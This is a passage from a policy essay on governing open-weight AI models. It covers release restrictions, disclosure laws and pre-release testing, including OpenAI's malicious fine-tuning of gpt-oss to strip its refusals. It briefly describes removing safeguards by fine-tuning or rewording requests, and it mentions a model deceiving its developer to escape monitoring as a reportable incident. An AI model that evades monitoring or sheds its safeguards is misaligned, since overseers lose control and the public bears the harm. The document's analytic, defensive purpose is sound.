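- acting against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission
- requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

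Techdirt's editor Mike Masnick was unconvinced. The title of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) goes on to accuse the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". The criticism has some merit. Controls on chips and distillation would still let a company publish the weights of any model it managed to train, but they would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to publish, and Anthropic would face less competition from them.

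Amodei and the signatories both opposed a ban on open models, but they disagreed about how much to assume before testing. The signatories thought openness might be one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei thought it at least as likely that open models would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, and wanted to settle the question by testing. He did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. If the government could then forbid its release, mandatory testing would become a restriction on releasing weights.

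### A release cannot be undone

A government that delays a release can still allow it a month later, but it cannot reverse a release once it has happened. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", and the companies that signed the letter agreed that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

This is a serious problem for trying other measures first. A government might rely on hosts to check their customers and on suppliers to screen orders for dangerous materials, then learn that attackers are getting past both. By then, the model that helped them would already be on thousands of computers. The government could restrict the next model, but it could not recall this one. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be "a costly mistake".

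Delaying a release can also do lasting harm. CDT cites the Supreme Court's view that prior restraints have irreversible effects. NTIA feared that researchers and investors might move abroad, and those who do may not come back.

Officials can gather some evidence before an open release by testing closed models, as NTIA proposed. That weakens the objection, but the short lag leaves them little time to act on what they find.

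### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to publish a model that would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case misuse would also cost $100 billion a year for as long as the weights circulate. The government looks two years ahead and has two options:

- **Publish at once.** The company releases the weights, and the government waits to see whether they cause harm.
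- **Delay for a year.** Testers find out for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the company may publish only if it is not.

If the company publishes at once, society gains $20 billion over two years. The expected harm is 10% of $200 billion, or $20 billion, so the net value is zero. A delay gives up the first year's benefits but leaves a 90% chance that the model proves safe and brings $10 billion in the second year, for an expected value of $9 billion. Waiting for evidence while the model circulates therefore costs $9 billion more than restricting early.

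The result reverses if the model is less likely to be dangerous. At a 2% chance, publishing at once is worth $16 billion ($20 billion minus 2% of $200 billion), and delay is worth $9.8 billion. The two options are worth the same when the chance of danger, p, is about 5.3% (the solution to 20 − 200p = 10 − 10p).

The table changes one assumption at a time. Values are in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Publish at once | Delay for a year |
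|---|---|---|
| Original example, 10% chance of danger | 0 | 9 |
| 2% chance of danger | 16 | 9.8 |
| The government can recall the weights after a year | 9 | 9 |
| The year of testing reveals nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A foreign company publishes an equivalent model after a year | 0 | 0 |
| New defences cut the second year's harm by 80% | 8 | 9 |

Delaying a release would have no advantage if the government could recall the weights, because it could allow the release, learn from it and correct any mistake. Delay is also useless if testers learn nothing from it. NTIA argued that prohibiting releases would limit the evidence officials could gather. That is true of evidence about how people misuse a model in practice, but testers can measure many dangerous abilities before release.

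The foreign model removes the advantage of delay because the public gets the same benefits and dangers in the second year whatever the government decides. Assuming a one-year gap is also generous, given how quickly open models have been catching up with closed ones. New defences raise the value of publishing at once from zero to $8 billion, but they arrive too late to prevent the first year's harm.

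The size of the possible harm matters most. If a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much damage, $10 trillion a year, delay would be better even if the chance of a model being dangerous were one in 1,000. Nobody can estimate the danger of a real model that precisely. For an ability that could cause a pandemic, this uncertainty favours delay, as long as the government can reach the developer and no equivalent model is about to appear elsewhere. For limited harms such as phishing emails, it makes more sense to try other measures first.

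### Opening models only on evidence of safety

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would put the burden of proof on the developer. They propose that a developer publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that it can effectively mitigate the risks. Anthony Barrett had made a similar suggestion to NTIA in 2024. He wanted developers to offer controlled access first, and to publish weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a sufficient period.

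Under the Brussels proposal, government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model meets the standard. Most models would remain open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones.

A model above the threshold could still be available in a limited form. Vetted researchers might download it under security rules, much as they now obtain health records from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never hold the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that no tier of openness may be safe for some future models, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

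They want common standards because companies now make these decisions inconsistently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, an open model with few safeguards, soon scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general tests. Those tests do not measure the ability to help make such weapons, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check whether it was.

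Developers could adopt tiered release voluntarily, but a law requiring it would restrict the release of weights, and most of the objections to restriction would apply. An American law that made developers prove safety before publication could be a prior restraint, and foreign developers could ignore it. Models released to a limited group can also leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. But supervised access for researchers is the kind of alternative that Gomes thinks would reduce displacement.

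The harder problem is that developers may never be able to supply the evidence. Brief fine-tuning can still remove most safeguards from an open model, and Özcan and colleagues describe the more durable ones as early-stage. CDT warned in 2024 that nobody really knew how well the available tests measured risk. A strict standard would therefore amount to a ban on releasing models with dangerous abilities until safeguards improve. Supporters of tiered release could reasonably reply that such models should not be public. If a model only might have dangerous abilities, whether it could be released would depend largely on how much doubt the standard allows.

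Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States prohibited open models, users around the world would turn to Chinese ones, which may be more dangerous. He adds that American developers would lose the chance to spread better safeguards through their own releases. The United States would also find it harder to agree on safety standards with China, because only China would have advanced open models for the standards to cover.

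Hedlin argues against a general ban, and his argument has less force against a scheme that leaves most models open. His own proposal resembles tiered release in one respect. The government would set criteria for performance and safety, and pay American developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that met them. Developers would have a reason to prove that their models were safe, but those that could not would still be free to publish.

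## Disclosure duties for developers

A disclosure law lets developers publish a model but requires them to tell the public or officials what they know about its abilities, limits and dangers. The European Union and California already have such laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply their heaviest duties only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing, so those duties don't cover most open-weight models.

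### How disclosure can reduce harm

Information reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose a developer finds in pre-release testing that a model will write malicious software if a user splits the request into innocent-looking parts. If the developer publishes that result, a bank choosing a model could pick a different one or add its own filter. Researchers could repeat the test and show whether the developer had understated the problem. Officials could warn the owners of vulnerable computers or decide that a stronger rule is needed.

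A duty to publish can also change what a developer does before it publishes anything. A company that has to describe its safety tests has a reason to run some, and it may fix an embarrassing flaw before publishing. This is probably the most valuable effect for an open-weight model, since it comes before release.

Disclosure after release works much better for closed models than for open-weight ones. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a warning about that model, but it doesn't know who has copies and can't make those people read the warning.

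The developer of an open model may hear of misuse only if a victim, a journalist or the police trace the harm to the model. Open models also tend to go through several rounds of modification, often in different countries, which makes it hard to work out who is accountable. After these changes, the model may have a new name and none of its original documentation.

Disclosure mainly helps people who want to avoid causing harm. A criminal who reads that a model will write malicious software has a reason to download it.

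### What developers disclose voluntarily

Most developers already publish a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limitations. For *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the text for safety terms based on a US government list of AI risks, and recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy.

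Almost every model (99.6%) had some kind of model card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. But many of the safety sections were vague. A typical one might contain a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no description of any test or of the conditions under which the safeguards fail.

The keyword counts probably overstate how informative the cards are. Chae and colleagues found terms about information security in 288 cards and terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256. But the search terms for both categories include the word "capabilities", so a card that mentioned a model's multilingual capabilities would count towards both. If the 75.2% figure depends on the same search, it is probably too high as well.

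The number of times a model was downloaded explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these safety terms its card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. The weak link between downloads and documentation suggests that users are putting little pressure on developers to explain risks, which strengthens the case for a legal minimum disclosure requirement.

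### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models. It would add several things that current cards often omit:

- **Ancestry.** The developer would name the model it started from and any other models whose outputs it used for training, with an estimate of how much data they supplied.
- **Safety training.** The card would state whether people or another AI judged the model's answers during training, and who tried to break its safeguards.
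- **Observed behaviour.** The developer would report how the model responds to a harmful request when a user asks directly, rewords it, presents it as fiction or builds up to it gradually. It would also give the size of the test and say who or what judged the answers.
- **Resistance to tampering.** The card would report whether fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, and how much computing or effort that takes.

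Ancestry matters because a model can inherit behaviors from another model, which its developer may be unable to inspect. If a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's closed model, nobody outside the rival company may know why the new model refuses some requests and answers others. Listing a model's ancestry on its model card would at least let users know that this gap exists.

Anyone who modified the model would have to replace or update its model card, since test results for the original may not apply to the new version. Scores on standard safety benchmarks would be optional, which is a weakness because buyers would struggle to compare cards without common tests.

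Legal scholars have long argued that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices inform few people and crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. This is true of a company building a product, but less true of a hobbyist who installs a model through an app. The proposed card also has dozens of entries, so even a skilled reader might miss the few that matter.

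Developers would still assess themselves. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by repositories, but generally favour self-regulation. Their results give little reason to expect developers with poor model cards to adopt a longer card voluntarily.

### Three disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, while two American state laws cover only the largest general-purpose models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is the amended text of the RAISE Act.

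| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute that triggers the main duties | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
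| Whistleblower protection | General EU whistleblower law | Specific protection for safety staff | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Exemption for open weights | Partial, for models without systemic risk | None | None |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses 100 billion parameters to process each token and learns from 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 operations to train, or 1.8 × 10^25. That is above the EU's compute threshold but less than a fifth of the American one.

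### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These basic duties apply even to models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Guidelines from the European Commission, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* summarises, suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

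A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, it must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a model card can often supply this information. The developer must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. A developer that publishes weights under a more restrictive licence may not qualify for the exemption.

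An open release gives other companies only some of what they need, though the exemption assumes it gives them everything. Someone who has the weights can run new tests on the model, but can't tell from the weights what the developer trained it on or which earlier tests it failed.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that the model's abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate smaller models. The developer of a model with systemic risk must supply all the documentation, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers, so the public may see little of it.

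Many developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. It includes a standard form covering a model's training data, abilities, limits and intended uses.

### California

California defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment. By the time it releases a model above the threshold, a developer must publish a transparency report that lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A model card can serve as this report.

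A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies dangerous abilities and decides whether to release a model. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The law lets each company set its own risk thresholds and does not give the state power to block a release.

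The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The supervision condition leaves a large gap, because an attack on a hospital probably does not count if criminals direct an open model throughout, however much the model helped.

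The definition is stricter than some companies' policies in one respect. A developer may disregard dangerous information that the public can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore cannot excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answers. This keeps the baseline from shifting as companies release new models.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Two types of reportable incident fit open models poorly. The first is unauthorised access to weights that leads to injury or death, which hardly applies when anyone may download the weights. The second is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but nobody monitors private copies. Developers must also report harm from a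 catastrophic risk, but the 15-day deadline starts only when they discover the harm.

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) also includes the law's penalties and whistleblower rules. Only developers above the revenue threshold face the $1 million penalty. A smaller company that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to.

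Employees who work on safety risks may report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules may be especially useful for open-weight models, because an employee might reveal a hidden test result before the weights are public.

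### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws define deployment and catastrophic risk the same way, so New York will also treat publishing weights as deployment.

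New York also requires large developers to register by filing a statement every two years that names their main owners and contacts. They must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state, and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. This is stricter than a duty to publish a document, but it does not restrict the release of weights as long as any developer that files and pays may release what it likes.

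The regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, may require more information than the Act lists. It could ask developers of open models for results that matter less for closed ones, such as how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Eight days before Hochul signed the original Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so Congress is the larger threat to the state rules.

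In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. It would not have suspended state laws on the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have overridden AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) presents this as a benefit to startups and open-source developers. Overriding the law would also have removed one of the few American disclosure duties that now apply to small open models.

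The two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require model cards, incident reports and independent audits from the largest developers, with duties that increase with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, far more than under either state law. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel, at least, would leave Californians worse off than they are now.

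The FRONTIER Act also goes beyond disclosure by giving the commerce secretary power to issue emergency orders against a developer when catastrophe is imminent (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

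DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, that resembles the California and New York laws but also requires outside audits. A single federal standard would save developers from following several sets of rules. California and New York already provide for this in part by letting their regulators accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

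### Smaller models and foreign developers

The American thresholds exclude most open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found that only a few models, all closed, had passed 10^26 operations or seemed likely to. Newer open models may be large enough, but outsiders often cannot tell because developers do not have to disclose how much computing they used. A computing threshold is hard to enforce when developers keep their usage secret. The proposed safety card would help because developers would state on it whether a model is above or below each threshold.

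Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to danger. A developer can train a capable model with less compute by using the outputs of a stronger one, and neither state's definition mentions the compute used to train the stronger model. California's legislators recognised part of the problem, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

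People who modify open models mostly escape these duties too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to meet the EU's test for a significant modification. The American laws count someone as a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars stripping the safeguards from a huge model would therefore probably owe no report, even though the modified model may be much more dangerous than the original.

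Chae and colleagues suggest linking disclosure duties to a model's performance or how widely people use it, as well as to compute. This would cover more of the models that matter, but developers would have to run tests to learn whether the law applied to them. Requiring a short model card for every widely used model, and detailed risk reports only for the most capable, would limit the burden on small developers.

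On paper, disclosure duties can apply to foreign developers. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. California's definition of a frontier developer has no location requirement. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which could include a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan.

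Enforcement is harder when a company only uploads weights from abroad. A $1 million fine, even where regulators can collect it, is well under 1% of the cost of training a leading model. The EU's penalties are large enough to matter to a company that wants European business.

### Limits on compelled disclosure

American courts are most likely to uphold disclosure laws against First Amendment challenges when the laws require factual, uncontroversial information about a product, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985. A model's release date and supported languages should easily meet this standard.

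Requirements to assess risk are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of two California laws. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The one in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to give the assessments to officials on request. The court thought both laws probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

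A developer could make a similar argument against having to summarise its views on catastrophic risk. California could reasonably reply that its law concerns weapons and physical danger more than offensive speech, and that it requires companies to report on tests they designed themselves. Keeping the reports confidential may not protect the law, since the assessments in *NetChoice* were not meant for publication either. A law would be easier to defend if it required developers to report what they tested and what happened, but not their opinion of the result.

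These limits do not apply to the EU, which could become the main source of information about open models if American courts strike down the state laws.

### Publishing dangerous findings

A report that helps defenders can also help attackers. Publishing a refusal rate does little harm, but a list of the prompts that got past the safeguards, or of the weapon-making steps that the model explained well, could save an attacker weeks of work.

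Publishing a way to bypass a model's safeguards creates a longer-lasting danger when the weights are open. A company that finds a flaw in its closed model can fix it before publishing the details. The developer of an open model can release a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation, and the published method will keep working on it. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has this problem because it asks for the most effective way to bypass the model's safeguards. A developer could state how much effort the bypass took without describing the method.

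California and New York let developers remove details from published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the states' public records laws, and officials will publish only anonymous summaries.

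These protections are reasonable, but they also let companies hide embarrassing results. Neither law requires developers to send the state the unredacted version automatically, so officials may never learn that a redaction was unjustified. For an open-weight model, officials would need to see the full findings before release.

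## Testing models before release

Officials who see a developer's test results before release need to know which version of the model the developer tested. Developers of open models have often reported how frequently the finished model refuses harmful requests. That figure is useful to a business that plans to run the model as published, but it is a poor guide to what attackers can do, because they can remove the refusals and train the model further.

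### Which version to test

A useful test covers at least three versions of an open-weight model. The first is the published version, because most hosts and businesses will run it with few changes. The second is a version with its refusals removed, which shows what an unskilled attacker could get, since people upload such versions for anyone to download. The third is a version that testers have trained further for a harmful task and connected to tools such as a web browser, which shows what a skilled, well-funded attacker could achieve.

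Testers also need to compare the model's scores with those of existing models, to judge marginal risk, and with those of human experts, to see how close it comes to replacing a specialist.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The test assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could alter the model but not train one like it from scratch.

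The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, and they rewarded answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. The team then trained one version on biology and another on hacking, both with access to a web browser. OpenAI described the training only in broad terms and kept the altered weights private.

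The biology results show why it matters which version of a model is tested. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it stayed below the expert baseline of 54% even after extra training in that skill.

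Wallace and colleagues compared these scores with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model with a web browser.

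Fine-tuning for hacking achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The published model had never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon.

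An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching through software offline, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk and published the model. The test could have made the model look safer than it was, because the training data was small and had gaps, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. But the team also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

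OpenAI was also judging its own product, though SecureBio helped with some of the tests. A smaller developer might be unable to repeat the exercise, because it requires expensive computing and people who know how to do this kind of training. A government testing centre could do it instead if it received the weights before release.

Even a careful worst-case test goes out of date. The weights stay the same after release, but fine-tuning methods improve and people build better tools around the model. An attacker in two years' time may therefore be able to make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI could in 2025. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous.

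### Government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, the US testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. It and Britain's AI Security Institute published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. As well as the simulated network attack, they used a benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

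UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on this benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers ran only selected evaluations because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on this one benchmark.

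Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the network attack, but an attacker who keeps trying could have a much higher chance of success than that score suggests. If the true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. However, ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and the defenders of a real network might notice the failures.

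CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test measured whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct, so it can't show how much they would help an attacker.

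A separate test by the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Refusal rates evidently depend heavily on how testers word a task. Refusals may also lower a model's score on a test of ability, which is another reason to remove them before measuring what the model can do.

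CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested no version with the built-in safeguards removed. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Removing refusals would probably have made little difference to the exploit tasks, because GLM-5.2 never refused them. CAISI also had everything it needed to try hostile fine-tuning, which might have made a bigger difference.

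CAISI's earlier evaluations focused on how Chinese models compared with American ones. In April 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had assessed so far, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI had reported the same of Kimi K2 Thinking when Moonshot released it in November 2025.

The first of these evaluations, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to CAISI's parent agency, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but foreign developers have less reason to cooperate with a testing centre when officials use its results to promote American products.

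### Safeguards built in during training

If testers assume that an attacker will remove refusals, a developer can improve its test results only with safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The best-studied such safeguard is filtering hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without documents about biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about those threats and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

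The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The filter also removed many harmless documents, which could be a more serious drawback than the computing for a developer that wants its model to be good at biology.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused filters for hazardous content from an earlier model and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They removed the refusals from both models, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

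The two results may be compatible. Halving the data on a subject still leaves much to learn from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove all the hazardous documents. The gpt-oss model is also far larger, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A developer may not discover that its filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

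Other studies suggest that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It has been less durable when used to remove general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, or knowledge of narrow scientific topics. A filtered model may also find the missing information online. Web browsing was one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's altered biology model, so a test of a filtered model should include a search tool.

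Modular training is a newer idea in which a developer trains a model to keep a particular kind of knowledge in a separate part, which can then be left out of the published weights. In principle, vetted laboratories could use the complete model through a closed service while the public downloaded only the published part. In July 2026, Dario Amodei cited research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer, but gave no results. The method would need the same worst-case test as filtering, to find out whether hazardous knowledge had leaked into the published part and how much fine-tuning would restore what the developer had left out.

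### The American framework of 2026

President Trump created the voluntary review scheme by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The order directed security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The benchmark does not cover biology.

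Under the order, officials also cannot treat its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance, so they would need some other legal power to stop a release.

The White House finished the framework on 3 August. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the tests or a start date. Officials previewed the framework for selected companies the next day, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of its contents. A covered model had to be closed, be state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but the framework did not clearly define what counted as state-of-the-art or as a national security risk. During a review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and log who used it. The framework would not restrict open models after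 their release.

The voluntary scheme left out open models partly because it depended on cooperation that Chinese laboratories were unlikely to offer. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But this doesn't explain why American open models were exempt too. An industry campaign led partly by Nvidia seems to have contributed.

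The exemption for open models looked temporary from the start. Officials told companies at the preview that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. About a week later, WIRED reported a firmer plan. An official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once those models matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology.

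Officials worried that if only closed models could get the government's approval, companies might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American developers would have less reason to make them. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that this difference in treatment had begun to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing between models. Some officials also feared that a compulsory test lasting up to 30 days could slow AI development.

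The secrecy drew criticism from both left and right. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. They would be at a disadvantage if the government later added open models to the programme, because larger companies would already know the rules.

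The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House does not appear to have announced since then that the framework covers open models, so the exemption probably still stands. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed GPT-5.6 on Raschka's measure of general ability, although it may be weaker at hacking. The first open model to meet the reported standard could therefore come from a developer with little reason to volunteer for an American review.

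### Whether a test needs a power to block

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the government should review open models and ban those that fail. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), but argues that a mandatory review is ineffective if companies can still release models that fail it.

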